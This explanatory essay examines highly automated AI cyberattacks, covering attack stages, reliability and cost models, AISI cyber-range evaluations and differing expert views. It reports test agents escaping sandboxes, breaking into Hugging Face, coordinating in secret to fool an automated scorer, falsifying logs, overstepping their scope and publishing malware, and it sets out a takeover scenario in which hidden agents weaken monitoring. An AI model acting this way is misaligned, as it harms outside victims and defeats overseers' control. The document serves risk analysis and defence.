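# The risk of highly automated AI cyberattacks, deliberate and accidental

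## What an automated cyberattack is and how one can start

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, misuse or damage a computer system without its owner's permission. For decades, attackers have automated parts of the work with programs that follow fixed instructions, such as those that look for vulnerable machines or guess passwords in bulk. An AI agent, which is a language model with access to software tools, can plan an attack, try a step and use the result to choose the next one. A person can therefore hand over much more of an attack than before, perhaps all of it. Such an agent can also attack a system that no person meant it to attack.

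### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists break an attack down into goals that the attacker has to reach. A widely used catalogue from MITRE, a US non-profit, lists 15 of them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses an older chain of seven stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Five steps are enough to follow most cases: finding a target, getting in, gaining privileges, moving between machines and reaching the objective.

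An invented chain of garden centres has a web shop, office computers and a customer database. An attacker who wants the database first finds out which of the company's systems can be reached from the internet. The web shop runs on old software with a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. The attacker has an exploit, a working way to use that flaw, and uses it to take limited control of the web server. This gives the attacker a foothold, which is limited access to one machine inside the network from which they can go further. The web server's account cannot read customer records, so the attacker looks for a way to get administrator rights, then uses those rights to move from machine to machine until they reach the one that holds the database. This attacker's objective is to copy the database out of the network,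 but another attacker might aim to lock the files for ransom or shut down the tills.

Real intrusions are less orderly than a sequence of stages. Attackers pursue some of the goals on MITRE's list, such as staying hidden and keeping their access, alongside all the others. An attacker who reaches a dead end at any stage goes back to look for another route.

The garden centres could have prevented the break-in by installing an available fix for their old software. They could not have done this against a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, also includes flaws in hardware. Finding a zero-day usually takes much more skill than using a published flaw.

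### Degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, a person asks an AI model for advice and does everything else. In supervised execution, an AI agent carries out steps that a person chooses and checks. In end-to-end automation, an agent carries an attack from its first step to its objective without a person choosing or correcting any of the steps. A person may still order the attack and collect the proceeds.

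Companies that sell security tools have blurred the distinction between the last two. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) proposed a six-level scale, modelled on the one for self-driving cars, and applied it to products on the market. One of them, XBOW, had topped a leaderboard for finding flaws, and its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's security staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. Under the paper's strict test, a person who can veto any step is part of the system. Mayoral-Vilches works for a firm with a competing tool, and the verdict that full autonomy was "aspirational" dates from June 2025, but the test is sound.

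In autumn 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an espionage campaign, with people stepping in at critical decision points. Later publications describe the campaign differently. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first documented autonomous cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the same figure but states that nobody had yet reported a real-world, end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system.

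The stricter reading is more useful because the work left to humans limits the number of attacks. If skilled labour is the bottleneck and AI does 80% of it, the same staff can run five times as many attacks. If AI does 90%, they can run ten times as many. If AI does all of it, the limits are computing power, money and the supply of targets, rather than the size of the staff.

Fully automated hacking in a narrow setting is older than language models. On August 4, 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, the first large contest between automated hacking systems. More than 100 teams had entered and seven reached the final. According to DARPA's *CGC* page, the machines played on an isolated network, with software that the organisers had written for the contest and seeded with flaws. Each machine had to find the flaws, fix them in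 its own copies and exploit them in its opponents' copies, with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, earned its team 2 million dollars and an invitation to play against people at the DEF CON hacking convention that week. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, said that any finish but last "would be shocking", DARPA (2016) reported. The organisers had to adopt the machines' simplified format so that Mayhem could play, and it finished last, although it was ahead of some human teams for a while.

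That restriction was the weakness of the whole generation of systems. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that the 2016 systems could handle only the program formats and classes of flaw that the rules had fixed in advance, and that their methods did not carry over to ordinary software and networks. Language models brought general knowledge of software, the ability to write code and some ability to cope with surprises, but they also made frequent small mistakes.

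### Why long attacks are hard to automate

Small mistakes matter because an intrusion is long. Suppose an attack needs *N* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is

$$P = p^{N}$$

An agent that has a 95% chance of completing each step of an attack would have about a 19% chance of completing all 32 steps of a 32-step attack (0.95^32).

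Under the same formula, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% allows an attack about five times as long with the same chance of finishing. At 95%, that chance drops below one half at 14 steps. At 99%, it does so at 69 steps, a figure that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses as its baseline. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that, for AI agents in general, progress that looks slight on single steps can look abrupt on long tasks.

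Dropping the assumption that one failure ends the attempt changes the result even more. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its failed steps, the effective reliability of each step rises to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. For an agent with 95% reliability and a 32-step attack, that gives:

| Share of failed steps the agent repairs | Effective reliability per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
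|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 19% |
| Half | 97.5% | 44% |
| Four in five | 99% | 72% |
| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 85% |

Recovering from errors matters as much as avoiding them. An agent that makes an error in one of every twenty steps but fixes four out of five errors does as well as one that makes an error in one of every hundred steps and fixes none. The agents of 2025 were weak at recovering. The *International AI Safety Report* lists their typical failures in long attacks: issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had already done, and getting stuck on simple errors until a person helped.

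The formula fits real agents only approximately. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure explained results on a set of research-engineering tasks well. Each agent had something like a half-life, a task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) checked the formula against 23,392 runs of ten models and found some steeper declines. By the formula, one model, Qwen3 30B, should have succeeded on 33% of tasks about four times as long as the short ones, but it succeeded on 22%. Early errors seem to make later ones more likely, because the agent builds on its own bad work. Yet the average success rate across all ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to about 50% on long ones and then stopped falling, a gentler decline than the formula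 would suggest. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent errors are only a reasonable starting assumption, and that runs tend either to go well or to go completely wrong.

That split is not much of an obstacle for an attacker. Someone who can make ten independent attempts, each with a 19% chance of success, has an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. This calculation no longer holds if a defender notices the first failed attempt and closes the way in, or if a flaw in the agent makes all ten attempts fail at the same place.

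### How an attack can start

A highly automated attack can be deliberate or accidental. If a criminal group tells an AI agent to steal the garden-centre chain's customer data, the attack is deliberate, however much of it the agent carries out. In an accidental attack, an AI agent attacks a real system that no person meant it to attack. This can happen in several ways.

An agent can mistake a real target for a test target. Say the garden centres hire a security firm, which tells an agent to break into a copy of their network. The firm builds the copy inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. If someone has left the sandbox open to the internet, the agent may find the real web shop and attack it too while trying to follow the firm's instructions.

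An agent can also go outside its scope (the systems and actions it is authorised to use) to finish a task, even if the task has nothing to do with hacking. Suppose an accountant at the company asks an agent for a sales report. The agent has no access to one of the databases it needs, so it gets in with an administrator's password that it finds elsewhere on the network. It does this because it needs the data for the report, not because it was misled about the target.

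An attack can be partly deliberate and partly accidental. A criminal may order an agent to attack one company, and the agent may then attack that company's suppliers, which the criminal did not intend.

Finally, code can spread further or faster than its author meant. This happened without AI on November 2, 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction on appeal, describes the facts. Morris wanted to show how poor the security of computer networks was. He designed the worm to spread widely but use too little computing time for anyone to notice.

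To keep copies from piling up, the worm checked whether a machine already had one. Morris worried that other programmers would protect their machines by faking the answer "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often each machine would be checked. A computer that answered "yes" 70 times would collect ten more copies, and only a shutdown, which typically came every week or two, would clear them. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Cleaning up cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

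Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage, but the court held that the law required intent only for the unauthorised access. Morris meant to enter the computers but not to disable them, so the worm was a deliberate attack with accidental effects. Some effects of the far costlier NotPetya malware in 2017 were also accidental.

A programmer who read Morris's code could have spotted the one-in-seven rule and questioned it. An AI agent's choices are not written in code that anyone can read beforehand, which is why much of the evidence about such agents comes from watching what they do when run.

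### How testers measure what an agent can do

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise that an agent solves by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. The British government's AI Security Institute began with these tasks because a computer can grade them by checking whether the agent returned the right string, and because public competitions supply records of how long people needed (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). But players post solutions online, so a model may have seen them in training. Most tasks also run on a single operating system, on a handful of machines that can all connect to one another, with few false trails and no one watching for intruders. A pass-or-fail grade doesn't show how far a failed attempt got, so testers add checkpoints or read the logs.

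Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities use real software with published flaws. An agent's score depends heavily on how much information it receives. In an early experiment that Dotterrer and colleagues cite, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when they had the published descriptions, but performed poorly on flaws they had no prior knowledge of. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can exploit flaws than that it can find them.

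A cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks, comes closest to a real intrusion. A good one has several operating systems, barriers between its parts, irrelevant machines to waste an attacker's time, and monitoring tools. The agent has to use what it learns in one part of the network in another, and testers can check whether it caused a particular effect, such as disrupting simulated industrial equipment, as well as whether it found a flag. Ranges still leave out parts of a real intrusion. Those Ghanem described in early 2025 gave the agent initial access at the start, so success on them didn't show whether it could break in.

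None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. Measuring uplift requires a study in which some people work with the model and others work without it.

Testers often switch off a model's cyber safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitors that stop a released model from helping with attacks. They do this because developers need to know what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole a copy of the model. With the safeguards on, a failed run could mean either that the model was unable to do the task or that it declined. The results therefore measure what the model is capable of, and an ordinary user of the released product may get much less help. Testing this way also creates an agent that has instructions to attack and nothing to make it refuse, so only the sandbox keeps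 it from reaching other people's computers.

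## Three views of the danger

People who study automated attacks disagree about what makes them dangerous. One view is that AI removes the shortage of skilled labour that used to limit the number of attacks. Another is that AI only speeds up familiar attacks, and that ordinary security measures still determine who suffers a break-in. Others worry more about the AI agents themselves than about criminals, because a capable agent can attack a system without anyone telling it to. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on security, holds more than one of these views.

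### Cheaper attacks and more targets

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, many without basic security measures, yet only a small fraction seemed to fall victim to an attack each year. The classic model of security could not explain this. In that model a defender, Alice, faces an attacker, Charles, who knows her defences and adapts to them. Alice is only as secure as her weakest link, so she has to guard against every possible attack, which most internet users did not come close to doing.

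Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research looked for the explanation in what attacks cost. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) contrasts scalable attacks, such as a fraudulent email sent to a million addresses, with targeted attacks, such as two weeks spent working through one company's network. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on the number of people attacked, whereas a targeted attack takes effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people, so a targeted attacker has to compensate by choosing victims worth far more than average. That works only if the attacker can tell who is valuable and a few victims hold most of the value. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley concludes that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense, because criminals who want money have to expect a profit.

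An attack pays, on average, when

$$pV > C$$

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is what success is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of the attempt. The lowest value at which an attack pays is therefore *C*/*p*. An AI agent reduces *C* by replacing skilled hours with computing time. The attack doesn't become quite as scalable as a mass email, since every new target still uses some computing time, but each extra target may cost dollars where it used to cost thousands.

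The following figures are invented. Suppose there are 100,000 companies, and 1,000 of them are worth at least $50,000 to a criminal. Suppose also that each time this threshold is halved, the number of companies that meet it doubles. The chain of garden centres is worth $20,000 to a criminal.

| | Skilled person | Person supervising an agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
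| Chance of success | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Lowest value at which an attack pays | $50,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Companies worth attacking | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected profit from attacking the garden centres | −$6,000 | $3,000 | $1,900 |

A skilled criminal would not attack the garden centres, however poor their security. An agent makes them worth attacking, even if it succeeds only half as often as the person it replaces. In this example, a supervised agent earns more per attempt than an agent working alone, but the supervisor can watch only a limited number of attacks at once.

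The size of the effect depends on how value is spread among the targets. If the number of companies worth at least *v* falls in proportion to 1/*v*, as in the table, a tenfold drop in cost gives attackers ten times as many targets. If a few companies hold much more of the value, so that the number falls in proportion to 1/√*v*, the same drop gives them about three times as many.

Attackers also have to choose targets and turn access into money, which Herley lists among their constraints in his later paper. Suppose a criminal spends $2,000 worth of time on each successful attack negotiating a ransom or selling the data. The lowest worthwhile value for the agent working alone then rises from $1,000 to $3,000, and the number of companies worth attacking falls from 50,000 to about 17,000. For the skilled person, the extra $2,000 makes almost no difference. The remaining human work therefore matters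 more as break-ins become cheaper, and a forecast that counts only the cost of hacking will overstate the number of victims.

The computing cost of a break-in can now be partly estimated from tests. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's models and had them attack a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in at a median cost of $168. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) judges that this price is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. Nobody was defending the network, so the figure is a better guide to *C* than to *p*.

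The NCSC responded to the test on 1 December, the day AISI published it. It opens its post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by saying that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government-backed security standards. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and it expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, to reach comparable capability during 2027. It acknowledges in the same post that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation today, and says that defenders would probably be able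 to detect such attacks.

Defenders can use AI too, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that it will help them less than attackers, at least in the short term. Martin (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Automated tools do well when they get a clear signal of success. Attackers have one, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but defenders often don't. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a failed defensive action can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. For example, a faulty update might cut off every employee who works from home. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders must still pay for skilled labour after attackers no longer need to.

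Attackers still need some skilled labour, though. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, attributed the growing risk to AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record, a security news site. If that is still true, the middle column of the table is more accurate than the last one.

Cheaper attacks should lead to more attacks, against victims who used to be too small to bother with. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but as late as September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces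 ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 24 November the NCSC said that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Cheaper attacks would explain that rise, but so would existing attackers merely changing their tools. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a count of all attacks, or some sign that smaller victims are being hit.

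### Ordinary security still decides

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into real organisations' systems. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks both cases confirm what security staff already knew. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he notes that the Anthropic agents got in through weak passwords, reused credentials and pages that should not have been open to the internet. He argues that the steps of an attack are the same whether a person or an AI agent takes them, so "the controls that stop one stop the other." OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McKerchar sees that attack as a failure of containment more than the work of a new kind of attacker, and says the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome.

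He therefore advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and watch the ones they do expose. They should block attack techniques as well as particular published flaws, and take special care over identity, because a stolen password is as useful in an automated attack as in a manual one. They can do all of this without knowing whether an attacker uses AI.

The cost argument is consistent with this view, since good security lowers *p*. For an agent that costs $100 a run, attacking the garden centres stops paying when the chance of success falls below 0.5%. If installing updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login cut that chance from 10% to 0.4%, the expected takings would be $80 a run, and a criminal looking for profit would go elsewhere.

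McKerchar concedes that attack tools now arrive in days rather than weeks, according to research by Sophos, so he wants organisations to rehearse a response that runs at machine speed. He also accepts that the behaviour of the model itself has become a practical security concern. He was struck by an attack that an Anthropic model devised on its own during a test. The model published malicious software, which people outside the test then installed. "Authorising a model to attack a target does not bound where it goes", he writes, and he warns companies that an agent testing their systems may also attack their suppliers.

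His evidence supports only part of his conclusion. A break-in through a weak password shows that weak passwords are dangerous, but not that a network without them would have kept the attacker out. McKerchar notes that OpenAI's agent got past a stronger barrier, escaping its sandbox by exploiting a zero-day. Sophos also sells security products, so it benefits if the ordinary measures remain valuable. That doesn't mean he is wrong, and the NCSC, which sells nothing, gives much the same advice.

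The analyst firm Constellation Research doubted the disclosures for another reason, writing in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* that "It's tough not to be cynical and think this is marketing". Its analyst Esteban Kolsky thought that Anthropic was measuring its talent against OpenAI's, and his colleague Chirag Mehta summed up the message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." The firm noted that the disclosure could advertise the models both by showing that they could hack and by reporting that the newest of the three had stopped once it recognised that it was on the internet, which is a reason to buy it. Kolsky also thought it unclear whether the models were really escaping on their own, since neither attack would have happened without prompts written by people.

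Constellation Research offers no evidence that the incidents did not happen. The disclosure was also not wholly flattering to Anthropic, which had missed the earliest break-in, in April, until OpenAI's announcement led it to review 141,006 test runs. McKerchar took the self-audit as a sign of responsible behaviour, though he thought the timeline could have been better. The suspicion is a stronger objection to the interpretation that newer models behave better. Three isolated incidents with three different models support that interpretation very weakly, as Anthropic acknowledged when it said it would need more testing to be confident. Constellation Research also took the danger seriously, and told companies not to share Anthropic's "cautious optimism" that tighter controls would prevent a repeat.

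Predictions of disaster in this field have often been exaggerated, which is a general reason to be cautious about new ones. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that there had been "a lot of hype in the past" about ever more catastrophe. Someone who has heard such warnings for years may reasonably want to see victims before changing a security budget.

### How the NCSC holds both views

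The NCSC's statements can look inconsistent. On 24 November, a week before its post about a step change, the agency wrote that attackers' AI agents were not exploiting new weaknesses and that the attackers' tools gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. But according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), it also credited the same tools with "an uplift in capability".

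The two statements are consistent if capability can mean either the kinds of thing an attacker can do or how much an attacker can get done. An agent can try every known weakness against every machine, at any hour and for little money, without using any new techniques. The NCSC says that agents work faster than people without such tools, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run at scale. An attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Horne made the same point when he said that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient.

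The agency agrees with McKerchar about the remedy. It says organisations could have prevented nearly everything it has seen by following established good practice, and that AI has made that practice more important. Herley's puzzle helps to explain why. In 2010 many people with poor security escaped attack because they weren't worth a skilled person's time. If AI removes the protection that the cost of labour provided, organisations that had managed without ordinary security will start to need it. McKerchar's view of what stops an attack is therefore compatible with the cost argument, which is about how many organisations will need to stop one.

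They still differ over the strongest models. The November post was about what criminals were doing with cheap, widely available tools, while the December post was about what the most capable models did to a network that AISI had carefully secured and built without any deliberate way in. If the models' success there carries over to defended networks, following good practice will lower *p* by less than McKerchar expects, and the older advice will be necessary but not enough. The NCSC has already made its own advice more demanding, and now wants organisations to update internet-connected systems within hours rather than days.

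### Attacks without an attacker

Every argument so far rests on the assumption that someone wants the attack to happen. An agent that attacks in order to finish a task will attack whatever seems to be in its way, without weighing the victim's value against the effort, so having little worth stealing is no protection. If attacks can start this way, their number depends on how many agents people run, how capable the agents are and how often they overstep, and it could rise even if criminals stopped launching attacks.

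Anthropic's review found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million such runs would produce about 21. But all three break-ins involved the testing environments of one outside partner, and the agents had instructions to hack something. The rate could be far lower for an agent that does someone's accounts, so multiplying this figure by the number of agents in ordinary use would not give a reliable estimate.

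Ajeya Cotra made the most alarming version of the case in an August 2026 essay, written in a personal capacity. She had just helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, had set up ways to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined in the attack. Most of those 700 attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated program would score their work, so that they could fool it. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had separately broken out of their sandboxes.

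Cotra bases her argument on the pace of change. By July, agents were cooperating in large numbers on cheating projects that outlasted any one agent's run, and trying to falsify the records of what they had done. Six months earlier, the typical published example of an AI system cheating on a test was a single agent that altered the test or opened a file of answers. She sees growth in scale, cooperation, deception and the ambition of the agents' goals. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company, outside its control. She expected the most advanced agents to be capable of this within about six months, or by around February 2027.

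She then describes how AI systems could take control from people. The hidden agents would recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, until the agents in effect ran the company and the development of its future models. By then, governments and armed forces might also depend on those models. She judged the Hugging Face attack to be "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating six months earlier.

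Cotra also concedes that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and were hardly trying to hide from people, and that no agent managed to alter its logs after the fact in the one week of records that the investigators examined. But she thinks the agents could easily have worked harder to deceive human investigators if that had been their aim, and that the next group might do so, in which case this could be the last clear warning.

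One reader asked how a takeover could happen so soon. The reader considered robots, biological weapons, nuclear weapons, superhuman persuasion and an industrial base belonging to the agents as possible means, and thought most of them would not exist within six months. Another reader replied that the six months applied only to the first step, the hidden group inside a company, and that everything after it would take longer. The second reader's interpretation of the essay is better, and it makes the forecast less startling and easier to check.

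It also shows how much depends on the later steps. That second reader counted six steps after the first. To use a made-up figure, if each had an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others, all six would have a 26% chance (0.8^6). The steps wouldn't really be independent, because agents that had disabled the monitoring would find every later step easier. But at several points, people would also have to keep supplying computing power and handing over work without noticing anything wrong. The claim of "more than 50%" is an impression of severity, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. Cotra has much stronger evidence about what the agents did than about where it leads.

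Other replies questioned the diagnosis. One reader asked why OpenAI had not simply run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. Another suggested that "rogue" was the wrong word for a system that was trying very hard to complete its task and had found that hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. This description fits the motive Cotra reports for the attack, which was to learn about the scorer, but it fits less well with her observation that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and that they often helped others with no particular benefit to themselves.

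McKerchar gave his containment explanation before METR and Redwood Research published these findings, so he had not seen the evidence about cooperation and motives. His explanation is partly compatible with Cotra's, since better containment would have prevented the attack whatever the agents' motives. The two explanations differ on how much danger remains once the containment is fixed. Fixing it removes most of the danger if the attack came from a faulty setup. But if the attack came from misalignment, meaning that a model acts against what its developers or users intend for reasons that lie in the model, the same tendency will appear wherever agents have enough access, including inside the companies that build them.

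### Where the views part

The cost argument is strongest if an agent can carry out an attack from start to finish. McKerchar's confidence in ordinary security depends on whether agents that succeed in tests can also succeed against hardened, defended networks. If AI mainly helps experts, existing attackers will get more done, whereas large gains for beginners would add new attackers. Attacks using AI agents so far should show whether attackers are reaching victims who were once too small to be worth the effort.

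Cotra's view requires different evidence: how OpenAI's test agents came to attack Hugging Face, and whether other companies' agents have attacked outside systems without being asked to. Whether those cases come from errors in the setup or faults in the models affects how far safeguards can be trusted, since a filter that refuses a criminal's request may not stop an agent that has received an innocent one. However an attack starts, the damage depends on whether defenders can keep up and on how much harm a single attack can do before somebody stops it.

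## Can AI agents carry out an attack from start to finish?

In April 2026 an AI agent completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Earlier that year, the usual view was that agents could not carry out an attack from start to finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that they could not reliably complete long attacks on their own because they lost their way or got stuck on simple errors. The April result made that finding out of date, and in December AISI reported that two newer models had broken into a much better-secured network in every run they finished.

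All of these agents began with some access to the network they attacked, so the tests don't show that an agent can break in from outside.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The April result came from one of two cyber ranges that AISI used for its early tests of whole attacks. This range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate zones, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The agent has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To do this, it must survey the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer a program. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

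In the attempts described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent works in a loop in which the model writes down its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. It has the usual hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. When the record grows too long for the model to take in, the software condenses it so that the agent can continue. The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, which let testers see how far a failed attempt got.

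The other range, Cooling Tower, has only seven steps, but they lead to an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

Both ranges are easier than a real company's network. AISI planted the flaws, so there is always a way through, and the agent starts with access to the network. Nobody is watching for intruders, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

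### What more computing buys

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

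The best run was further from success than its step count suggests. The study estimated that the whole attack would take an expert 14 hours, and the 22 completed steps made up only about six of those hours. On average, the completed steps would have taken an expert roughly 16 minutes each, compared with about 48 minutes for each of the ten remaining steps. AISI later raised the estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

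The study also varied the number of tokens. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

$$S(T) = a + b\log_{10}T$$

Here *S* is the average number of steps completed, *T* is the number of tokens, and *a* and *b* depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in the token budget therefore adds the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent can get these gains by spending more money, without any particular skill.

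Extra spending becomes less effective fairly quickly, though. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, in AISI's later figures, 16 steps with 100 million, so a tenfold increase in tokens added about 6 steps (*b* ≈ 6). At that rate, completing the other 16 steps would take about 380 times the larger budget. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with this model costs roughly $85, so a run that would complete all 32 steps on average would cost about $32,000. That figure is only an illustration, because the calculation extrapolates far beyond the budgets AISI tested. But it does suggest that an attacker in February 2026 would have done better to wait for a new model than to spend more on the old one.

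### The first completed attacks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, doing so in three of ten attempts with the same 100-million-token limit. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts.

The average implies that the seven failed attempts completed about 18 steps each. If the agent had been equally likely to fail at every step, as in the simple formula for long attacks, a 30% completion rate would mean 96.3% reliability per step, and the failed attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed attempts got further than that, which fits the finding that the later steps are the hard ones.

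The model did not complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range.

A newer version of the same model soon did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI takes the newer version's results as a sign that capability can jump without the release of a new model. Its improvement over the older version, from three to six completions of The Last Ones, is weak evidence for this. If both versions had the same underlying success rate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time.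 The completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had managed it before.

### How fast agents are improving

With only two ranges, AISI could not draw a reliable trend from completed attacks, so it used shorter tasks to measure the speed of progress. Each task requires an agent to find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system, and has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that AISI expected it to succeed on 80% of similar tasks that would take an expert, rather than the model, 16 minutes.

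If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown from *H*₀ to

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that *d* was eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. METR, which measures the same thing for software engineering, has results that imply 4.2 months over the same period. The difference between these figures compounds quickly:

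| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to get from 16 minutes to 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 50 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 29 months |
| METR, software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 26 months |

The February estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend line, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

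By then the tasks were becoming too easy to measure time horizons reliably. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the limit on tokens. A time horizon can't be calculated for a model that hardly ever fails. AISI could still calculate one because it allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges. That limit makes every model look weaker than it is. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes both how hard a task an agent can solve and how fast the frontier seems to move.

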